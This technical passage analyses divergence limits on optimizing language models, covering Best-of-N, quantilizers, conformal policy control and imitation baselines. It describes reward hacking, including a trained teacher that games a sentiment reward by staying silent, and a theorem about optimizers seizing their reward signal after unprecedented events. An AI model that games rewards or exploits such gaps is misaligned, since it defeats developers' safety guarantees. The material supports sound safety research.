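The same budget guarantees different levels of safety under different limits, so it is more useful to fix the guarantee and compare the rewards. Suppose the baseline causes some harm once in a million answers, and the developer wants a guarantee that the optimized policy causes it at most once in 100,000. For each limit, the table shows the largest budget that guarantees this and the highest mean reward possible within that budget, again assuming that rewards follow a bell curve.

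| Limit | Largest budget, nats | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.000014 | 0.005 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.000081 | 0.009 |
| Rényi, order 5 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| Rényi, order 6 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Rényi, order 7 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Max-divergence | 2.30 | 1.75 |

Under KL and at order 2, the guarantee leaves the developer with practically no benefit from optimization. The budget becomes substantial only from about order 6 or 7. For a policy that makes the harm exactly ten times as likely, the harmful answers contribute 10^α × 10^(−6) to the sum in the Rényi divergence of order α, and the harmless ones contribute about 1. Below order 6, the harmful part is small compared with 1, so the policy has a tiny divergence and only a tiny budget can exclude it.

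In general, the turning point is near the Rényi order ln(1/p)/ln M, where p is the baseline probability of the harm and M is the largest factor by which the developer will let that probability increase. If M is 10, the turning point for a one-in-a-billion harm rises to order 9. A developer who worries about rarer harms therefore needs a higher order, at which the divergence is harder to estimate.

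KL allows little gain in the table because each budget has to guard against the worst policy within it. If the developer knew that training had produced the exact optimum, the worst one-in-a-million event would be the top-scoring millionth of the baseline's outputs. The exponential tilt could then gain 0.49 before making that event ten times as likely, and the order-2 optimum could gain 1.13. Much of the gain lost to the KL guarantee is therefore lost because the developer doesn't know which policy training has produced. Even with that knowledge, both policies gain less than the capped policy, which gains 1.75 with the same protection.

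### What Best-of-N achieves

Best-of-N can return an output y only if y is among its N draws from the baseline P. The probability of this is at most N × P(y), so best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as the baseline does, however bad the reward model is. If rewards never tie, the density ratio between best-of-N and the baseline is N × v^(N−1) for the output at quantile v of the baseline's rewards (v = 1 is the best). This ratio is enough to calculate the KL, Rényi and max-divergences.

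The KL divergence of Best-of-N from the baseline is at most ln N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.40 nats for N = 10. Researchers long treated this formula as exact. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) credits Ahmad Beirami and colleagues with proving that it is an upper bound when there are finitely many outputs, all with different rewards. Mroueh extended the bound to rewards that can tie, and showed when it is exact. In the bathroom example with the faulty rewards, Best-of-10 gives the detailed answer 96% of the time and the dangerous one 1.0% of the time. Its KL divergence is 1.06 nats, well below the bound, because many draws tie when there are only three possible answers.

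Mroueh derives an upper bound of (N−1)²/(2N−1) on the chi-squared divergence of Best-of-N from the baseline, and similar formulas for other orders. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, Best-of-10 earns a mean reward of 1.54. The table compares this with the mean reward of the best policy that has the same divergence.

| Divergence | Value for Best-of-10, nats | Best mean reward at that value |
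|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| Max-divergence | 2.30 | 1.75 |

Best-of-10 is almost optimal for its order-2 Rényi divergence and within about 8% of the optimum for its KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that Best-of-N came close to the KL optimum in tests on real tasks. Best-of-N is less efficient under a cap on ratios, because only the very best outputs of Best-of-10 have a ratio near 10. To match a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth, Best-of-N needs N = 16, which requires a cap of 16 instead of 10.

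Soft Best-of-N smooths the selection by drawing N outputs and picking one at random with weights e^(U(y)/T), where U(y) is the output's reward and T is a temperature. This raises an output's probability over the baseline by at most a factor of N or e^(R/T), whichever is smaller, where R is the range of the rewards. Aminian and colleagues find that the smoothing reduces reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor.

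*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the other variant, Best-of-Poisson. It draws N outputs, where N is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest reward. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the baseline, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of an exponential tilt with the same mean reward. Best-of-Poisson's largest density ratio relative to the baseline is μ + 1, the average number of draws.

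The researchers regard uniform rewards as a mild assumption because one can replace any score with its rank. But this changes what the system optimizes. An output in the top millionth ranks barely higher than one in the top hundredth, but if raw scores follow a bell curve, its raw score is much higher. With those raw scores, the ratio of an output's probability under the exponential tilt to its baseline probability has no upper limit. The same ratio for Best-of-Poisson is bounded, so Best-of-Poisson cannot be close to the tilt in the tail.

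### Optimizing an unreliable reward

The comparisons so far measure the reward being optimized. If the reward model makes mistakes, a limit that permits less optimization can produce better answers.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how close a system can come to a good policy when it can only sample from the baseline and score the samples. They assume bounded rewards and a reward model with root-mean-square error s on the baseline's outputs. The shortfall depends on the good policy's coverage C, which is the ratio of its density to the baseline's, averaged over the good policy's outputs. This equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the baseline. For any such method, there are cases where it falls short of the good policy by at least s√C/4.

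For Best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about C/N + s√N, ignoring constants and logarithms. The C/N term reflects the risk that none of the N draws is good, and the s√N term reflects the growing influence of the reward model's errors as N increases. The best N balances the two and leaves a shortfall of about C^(1/3) × s^(2/3). If C is close to 1 and s is 0.01, that is about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the best conceivable method. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N does better in general. Best-of-N does match the best method's rate when the good policy's maximum ratio is limited, not just its average ratio.

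They achieve the optimal rate with a chi-squared penalty. If the penalty is χ² times β/2, the best policy is

r(y) = max( 0, (U(y) − λ)/β ),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same straight line as under the order-2 limit. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in *Correlated Proxies*: the reward model's average error under the new policy is at most s times the square root of that policy's coverage.

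The straight line also caps the ratios much lower than the exponential does. No ratio exceeds 1 + (largest reward − baseline's mean reward)/β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, that bound is at most 21, compared with 485 million for a KL penalty. The two penalties are comparable at the same β because χ²/2 and KL are nearly equal for small changes. With the faulty bathroom rewards and β = 0.05, the chi-squared optimum gives the dangerous answer 0.93% of the time, compared with 56% for the KL optimum.

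Huang and colleagues sample from this policy by estimating λ from one batch of draws and then accepting or rejecting draws from another. More draws bring the result closer to the intended policy without increasing the optimization pressure, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while their method did not show this decline. The developer still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on s and C, which are usually unknown.

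Sriraman and Block object that the chi-squared method's advantage over Best-of-N depends on how one measures quality. They note that in the same experiments, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly gave better results or needed fewer samples. They replace mean reward with the win rate, how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from the baseline. They also change the measure of the reward model's error to ε_pw, the rate at which it misjudges which of two baseline outputs is better.

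With these measures, Best-of-N falls short of a good policy by at most N × ε_pw plus the good policy's hockey-stick divergence at a threshold slightly below N, up to constants and logarithms. No other method can do substantially better in the worst case. The N × ε_pw term follows from the event bound, since misjudged outputs become at most N times as common if no output's probability rises by more than a factor of N.

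Best-of-N still deteriorates when N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a penalty on the hockey-stick divergence at a threshold M, with a weight equal to the largest possible reward. The optimal policy under this penalty is the quantilizer with q = 1/M. An optimizer under a hard (ε, δ) bound would use its whole allowance on the best output, but under this penalty it doesn't exceed the cap, because each unit of probability above the cap adds at most the largest possible reward and the penalty subtracts that maximum. A smaller weight can lead to a more complicated policy. When the system approximates this quantilizer with N draws, the shortfall is at most about M × ε_pw, plus the good policy's hockey-stick divergence at M, plus 1/N, so more draws can only lower this bound.

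They also construct cases in which the chi-squared method has a shortfall many times larger than the quantilizer's, even with the best β. This is a strong result about win rates, but win rate is a poor measure of safety because an answer slightly worse than the baseline's and one that poisons the user each count as a single loss. A policy can win 95% of its comparisons and still cause far more serious harm than the baseline. Mean reward can reflect the difference if the true reward penalizes the harm heavily enough.

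Khalaf and colleagues prove that, when proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the mean true reward under Best-of-N and similar methods has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. It may always rise, always fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because steady improvement is one of the possible outcomes. A developer who finds a peak does know it is the only one. Their algorithm HedgeTune searches for the peak, but it needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

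### Setting the cap from data

A cap of M is hard to choose directly, because developers usually think in terms of an acceptable rate of harm. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose the cap from that rate. They use conformal methods, which set a threshold from held-out data with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample. The held-out data here are actions of the safe baseline whose outcomes people have already observed.

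The method starts with a policy Q that someone has optimized without any limit. It clips the density ratios at M and rescales:

Q_M(y) = min( Q(y), M × P(y) ) / ψ, where ψ = Σ min( Q(y), M × P(y) ).

The result ranges from the baseline P, when M is so small that every ratio is clipped, to Q, when M is so large that none are. The denominator ψ equals 1 minus the hockey-stick divergence of Q from P at M.

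As with CP-k, the rescaling raises the true cap, in this case from M to M/ψ. The increase is small if Q is fairly close to the baseline. With the optimized bathroom policy and M = 10, ψ is 0.958 and the true cap is 10.4. But suppose Q chooses a harmful action 99.9% of the time, the baseline chooses it once in a million times, and both policies give the other actions the same relative probabilities. With M = 10, clipping leaves a total probability of about 0.001, so the rescaling multiplies every probability by about 990. The harmful action then has a probability of about 1%, which is about 9,900 times its baseline probability.

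A developer who wants a firm cap on how much more likely any action can become could fill the missing probability with the baseline instead, using min(Q, M × P) + (1 − ψ) × P. No action is then more than M + 1 times as likely as under the baseline, and the harmful action has a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000.

*Conformal Policy Control* calibrates using the rescaled policy, so its guarantee does not rely on the nominal cap. For each candidate M, starting from the smallest, the program estimates the harm rate of Q_M from the baseline's data. It weights each recorded action by the ratio of its probability under Q_M to its probability under the baseline, so an action twice as likely under Q_M counts double. It then adds one imaginary observation with the greatest possible loss and the largest weight, in case the next action is the worst one. It stops when the estimate exceeds the target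 and keeps the last M that passed.

If the baseline itself meets the target rate a and no loss exceeds B, the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

a + max(a, B − a) × S,

where S measures how much the chosen M changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced by another. Prinster and colleagues prove this for exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so their program approximates them. They also stress that the guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration samples, and doesn't cover each individual situation.

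The formula suits common failures better than rare disasters. Suppose the loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and S is 0.01. A target of 20% then becomes 20.8%, which is a small increase, but a target of one in 100,000 becomes about 1%. The imaginary observation also makes low harm rates hard to certify. With n harmless calibration examples and a true cap of 10, it alone raises the estimated harm rate to about 10/(n + 10), so certifying a rate of one in 100,000 requires about a million examples.

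### Experiments with calibrated caps

The main experiments in *Conformal Policy Control* all use fairly high failure rates. One test, on medical questions, used a related method that sets a confidence threshold and does not clip density ratios. The method split answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the competing methods.

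In the second experiment, a program chose which examples to learn from in three regression datasets, about a robot arm, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The researchers marked some examples as forbidden, often including the most informative ones. With a target of 20%, the method controlled the rate of forbidden choices while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the control.

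In the third test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial task that imitates protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the task. The method kept this rate near the chosen target, and with targets above 60% the model also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. In a further test on a two-dimensional optimization problem with a target of 40%, the controlled search stayed well below the target and found solutions about as good as the uncontrolled search did, or better.

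These results show that a limit on ratios doesn't always reduce performance. They are weak evidence about severe harm, because the failures were only wasted attempts and the target failure rates were thousands of times higher than one in 100,000.

### The cost of sampling, and long outputs

A system that can only sample from the baseline P can optimize by discarding some of its draws. Rejection sampling draws y from P and accepts it with probability r(y)/M, where r(y) is the density ratio and M is its largest value. The average of r(y) under P is 1, so the system accepts one draw in M on average. An exact sample therefore takes an average of e^(max-divergence) draws, which is 10 for a limit of ln 10 and 1,024 for a limit of 10 bits. Sriraman and Block show that for any M there are cases in which every method needs about M draws, up to logarithmic factors, to come near a policy whose density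 ratios reach M.

If a small error is acceptable, the system can clip the largest ratios and use a smaller M. For the bell-curve rewards and a limit of ln 10, the system needs about 750 draws per answer to keep the total variation error to 1% for the KL optimum, 20 for the order-2 optimum and 10 for the quantilizer. The KL optimum has a higher reward but needs far more draws, which is one reason to train a model towards it instead of sampling.

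When a trained policy Q is available, the system can draw an output y from Q and accept it with probability min(1, M × P(y)/Q(y)). This produces the clipped policy from *Conformal Policy Control* after an average of 1/ψ draws, whereas drawing from the baseline takes an average of M/ψ. In the bathroom example, that is 1.04 draws instead of 10.4.

Long outputs make both methods much harder to use. Suppose training changes each token's probability only slightly, with log-ratios that average 0.02 nats per token, have a standard deviation of 0.2, and are independent across tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, a typical answer has a log-ratio of about 20, so the trained system is about 485 million times as likely as the baseline to produce it. If the developer clips the ratios of whole answers at 10, ψ is about 0.005. The system then needs about 210 draws from Q per answer, and the true cap on the ratio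 is about 2,100.

Sriraman and Block doubt that any good policy has a uniform limit on its probability ratios to the baseline, because modern outputs are so long, except when rewards are simply right or wrong. Even with right-or-wrong rewards, a modest improvement can require large ratios. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the baseline gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The baseline completes the whole task 0.6% of the time. If no whole attempt may become more than 10 times as likely as it was under the baseline, an optimized policy can complete the task at most 6% of the time. Training that raises accuracy to 99% per step would raise the completion rate to 37%, but this is 62 times the baseline rate and so exceeds the cap. With 1,000 steps, the same improvement per step makes completing the task about 10^18 times as likely.

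## When the baseline itself is not safe

Every event bound depends on the baseline's harm rate, so an error in that rate carries over into the guarantee. Suppose a developer believes that the baseline causes a harm once in 10 million answers, but the true rate is once in 100,000. With a divergence budget of ln 10, correcting the rate raises the max-divergence bound from one in a million to one in 10,000 and the order-2 Rényi bound from 0.1% to 1%. The KL bound rises only from 17% to 25%, but it was already too high to be useful.

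Such mistakes are likely when the baseline is a learned model. Developers may trust a group of people, but nobody can calculate how likely those people are to produce a given output, so developers train a model to imitate them and use that model as the baseline. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, a July 2025 conference paper by Cohen and colleagues, shows that a policy can stay close to the imitation and still be very far from how the people would behave.

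### From the imitation back to the people

Let T be the trusted policy, the distribution over outputs of the people whom the baseline P imitates. The paper's example is a coin that never lands heads under T but lands heads with probability 0.005 under both P and Q. D_KL(T‖P) is then 0.005 nats and D_KL(Q‖P) is zero, but D_KL(Q‖T) is infinite because Q produces an outcome that T never does. It is infinite whenever the probability of heads under Q is above zero.

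Cohen and colleagues present this as a failure of the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Strictly, the example doesn't test that rule, because it uses D(T‖P) instead of D(P‖T). But KL also breaks the rule when both divergences are in the right order. Suppose the probability of heads is 2^(−1,000) under T, 0.00001 under P and 0.05 under Q. Then D_KL(Q‖P) is 0.38 nats and D_KL(P‖T) is 0.007, but D_KL(Q‖T) is 34.5.

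Max-divergence does obey the rule, because density ratios multiply:

Q(y)/T(y) = Q(y)/P(y) × P(y)/T(y).

If the max-divergence of Q from P is at most ε, and that of P from T is at most ε′, then that of Q from T is at most ε + ε′. In the last example, the max-divergences of 8.5 and 681.6 nats add up to the 690.2 nats between Q and T. By the same product, a max-divergence limit of ε′ between P and T would also extend the KL and Rényi limits to T. Measuring from T instead of P would add at most ε′ to the KL divergence, or to the Rényi divergence of any order above 1.

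Training by prediction doesn't provide this limit. It minimizes the average of −ln P(y) over outputs that the people produced, which equals D_KL(T‖P) plus a constant. This loss increases a lot if the model gives too little probability to something the people do, but putting 0.1% of its probability on things they never do adds only about 0.001 nats, however terrible those things are.

An ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many candidate models, even has a worst-case limit in this direction. If the true model T starts with weight w in the average, the imitator's probability P(y) is at least w × T(y) for any output y, so D_∞(T‖P) is at most ln(1/w). The ratio P(y)/T(y) has no similar limit.

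*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary language models will make some errors even if their training data contain none. The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. T never produces these errors, so the max-divergence of P from T is infinite. Invented birthdays are not sabotage, but they show how far a model can depart from the flawless examples it imitates.

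### After something unprecedented happens

The main theorem in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* concerns an optimizer that exploits this gap. The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction in which every computable way of predicting is a candidate model. A candidate whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler candidates start with more weight. Each observation then multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability the candidate assigned to that observation.

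Now suppose something happens that has never happened before. According to the theorem, for any target below the highest achievable utility, there is a policy that exceeds the target from then on and has a KL divergence from the imitation of at most

b × ln 2 nats,

where b is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the utility function and the target, plus a constant. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.) The limit covers the agent's whole remaining life. It doesn't depend on how long that life is or how well the people behaved.

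The proof adds an instruction to each candidate program: once the event has happened, search for a policy that beats the target and follow it. This takes at most b extra bits, so the edited program starts with at least 2^(−b) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until the event occurs, so earlier data cannot change the ratio of their weights. When the event occurs, the edited programs therefore hold at least 2^(−b) of the total weight between them, and they all predict that the people will now maximize utility.

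A reinforcement learner's utility is the sum of its rewards, which takes very little code to describe. The theorem is worrying if the agent can get near-maximal reward only by unsafe means, such as seizing control of its own reward signal, and is capable enough to find them. The people being imitated would never use such means, but the imitator still assigns some probability to their doing so in a situation it has no data about.

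One reader of a LessWrong post about the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues objected that if a system can extrapolate reward to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. This may well be true of the imitator's usual predictions. But even if normal behaviour keeps almost all of the weight after the event, the optimizer can still exploit the remaining 2^(−b).

It is harder to say whether b × ln 2 is small in practice. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small, roughly the length of the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. If all of that code fits into 125 bytes, b is 1,000 and the divergence is at most 693 nats. That is far above the 10 or 20 nats per conversation in their experiment. But an agent allowed only 0.001 nats per token accumulates 693 nats after 693,000 tokens, and it can save them for the unprecedented event.

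Training the imitator on more data does little to make a larger KL budget safe. The bound changes only because the remaining unprecedented events become more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their proof uses the event "the clock has reached step T", since some later step always has a short description. After a trillion steps, for example, the next power of two is 2^40. After a million trillion, it is 2^60, and the exponent 60 takes no more binary digits to write than 40. Fairly simple steps like these keep coming at reasonable intervals, though the simplest future step may be extremely far away. The paper gives a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

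### Would a stricter divergence help?

Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for KL only, but an inequality in the appendix seems to give more. Let π* be the utility-maximizing policy. The twins' share of the weight means that, for every sequence of actions y after the event and whatever the agent observes,

P(y) > 2^(−b) × π*(y).

Dividing both sides by P(y) and 2^(−b) gives π*(y)/P(y) < 2^b, so the max-divergence of π* from the imitation is also at most b × ln 2. The same limit holds at every Rényi order. This conclusion isn't in the paper, but it follows from the proof. With a budget of b × ln 2, switching from KL to a stricter divergence would still allow the policy.

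With a smaller budget, the choice between KL and max-divergence matters a lot. Suppose b is 1,000 and the budget is 20 nats. Under KL, the agent can toss a biased coin when the event occurs, then follow π* with probability 20/693, or 2.9%, and otherwise copy the imitation. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence from the imitation is at most 20 nats. Under max-divergence, the probability of any outcome can increase by a factor of at most 485 million. If the imitation gives the harmful actions a total probability of about 2^(−1,000), they remain practically impossible. However, the theorem gives only a lower bound on that total probability, which could be much higher.

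### The experiment with the silent teacher

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, in the experiment described earlier where a model plays a teacher and learns to say nothing. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, served as the imitation and also played the student. A small sentiment model, DistilBERT, scored how positive each reply was. The researchers trained the teacher with PPO for six million steps, gradually raising the KL budget to its final value over the first half. They ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats per conversation and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

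With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which earned more reward by fitting more silent turns into 256 tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the baseline's transcripts "more complex/unpredictable" than the 20-nat teacher's in 96% of comparisons, and more so than the 10-nat teacher's in 71%. It judged the 10-nat teacher's transcripts more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher's in 82% of comparisons.

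These results support the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitation towards simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence, but they don't show that near-optimal policies are simple in general. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence is probably optimal for this reward, but not because it is simple.

The evidence that the imitation was at fault is more indirect. The researchers argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they infer that the trained teacher is more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, even though it is within 10 nats of the imitation.

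That calculation applies to a teacher who always falls silent, but the 10-nat teacher succeeded only some of the time. If it fell silent in 70% of conversations, the human rate would have to be below about one in four million for the two-category inequality for KL to give the same conclusion. The human rate may be that low, but nobody measured it. Even with a perfect baseline, a budget of 10 nats would allow a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations to become certain. The experiment therefore can't separate the weakness of KL from the faults of the imitation.

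### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is a different baseline, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator also gives weights to candidate models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. It keeps every candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those with higher weights. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

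Suppose three equally weighted models of an expert remain for the bathroom question.

| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Detailed | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ask the expert | – | – | – | – | 0.20 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average and gives the dangerous answer 2% of the time, even if model A is right. The cautious imitator never gives it on its own and asks the expert 20% of the time.

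If the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability they assign to any output y is at most T(y). Replacing T with the cautious imitator therefore never lowers the density ratios, so any policy that meets a KL limit relative to the imitator also meets it relative to the trusted people. Cohen and colleagues prove this for KL, and the same comparison of ratios works for max-divergence and every Rényi order above 1. The imitator also blocks the edited programs in the theorem, because it gives an action positive probability only if every kept model does, and the true model gives zero probability to things the people would never do.

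The true model always stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. The small chance of failure acts like the δ in an (ε, δ) bound, so certifying a harm rate of one in a million requires α to be less than a millionth of w. A smaller α means more requests for help. With A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over infinite time, is at most

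A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

The requests must therefore become rare eventually, but the bound can be enormous. In the researchers' toy example, a travel agent picks restaurant features for three clients, who quit if the choices don't match their tastes. There are about half a million candidate models, and α is 10^(−14). If all candidates start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10^50. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps, the imitator made only about 487 requests for help on average, or about 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client ever quit. This is encouraging, but the example was designed so that the true model was among the candidates.

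For real people, it almost certainly wouldn't be. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* lists this as one of its main weaknesses, along with the difficulty of choosing α. The method also takes too much computation to run. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

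Even a perfect version would restrict useful behaviour. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that people may reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria by steps they would never have taken themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

Consensus sampling is a related, more practical method that abstains instead of asking for help. But in their paper on it, Kalai and colleagues stress that it can't help when every model produces unsafe outputs. Models that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots. If they were all Bayesian imitators of the kind in the theorem, each would give the utility-maximizing actions at least a 2^(−b) share, and their agreement would not be evidence of safety. The follow-up method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* tries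 to identify unsafe models and exclude them from the decision, but it would have the same difficulty with a fault that all the models share.

### Measuring the baseline instead

A simpler defence of learned baselines is that the event bound contains only P(H), the rate at which the baseline itself causes harm, and not T. A developer who measures P(H) on the baseline's own outputs therefore doesn't need to know how closely the baseline resembles T.

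An imitation may well be safe if nobody optimizes it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. Their conclusion is compatible with the theorem about optimizers, because a behaviour with probability 2^(−b) will practically never appear in samples from the imitation and becomes dangerous only when an optimizer seeks it out.

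The number of samples limits how low a harm rate the developer can certify. If the true rate is p, n independent answers are all harmless with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n (the rule of three). To certify a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, the developer needs about three million answers, all harmless. If one is harmful, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total. If reviewers miss half of all harmful answers, the developer needs about six million answers with none flagged as harmful.

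The optimized policy needs a larger test because the baseline must be safer than the target. The table uses the baseline rates from the earlier comparison, a budget of ln 10, and a target of one harm in a million answers.

| Limit | Baseline rate needed | Harmless samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1 in 46 million | 140 million |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1 in 9 trillion | 27 trillion |
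| KL | about 1 in 10^1,000,000 | about 3 × 10^1,000,000 |

A large developer with automated help could conceivably review thirty million answers, though it is a lot. The defence is therefore reasonable for max-divergence and for high Rényi orders, but it fails for KL. Suppose the baseline has a harmful behaviour with probability 2^(−50), far too rare for any test to find. A max-divergence budget of 20 nats keeps that probability below one in two million, while a KL budget of 20 nats lets it reach about 60%.

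A larger sample doesn't help with situations that were missing from the test. Suppose that after release, users start making a new kind of request that accounts for 1% of the traffic, and the baseline answers one in a thousand of these harmfully. Its overall harm rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit inferred from three million harmless answers. An optimized policy with a cap of 10 could answer 1% of the new requests harmfully. The edited programs in the theorem are an extreme case, since they behave exactly like the originals in every test before the event.

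With a chatbot, the developer can collect the new prompts and sample the baseline on those too. This is much harder with an agent, because its actions change what happens next. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients will need. The developer would therefore have to let the baseline deal with real clients to find out how often it would ruin these relationships.
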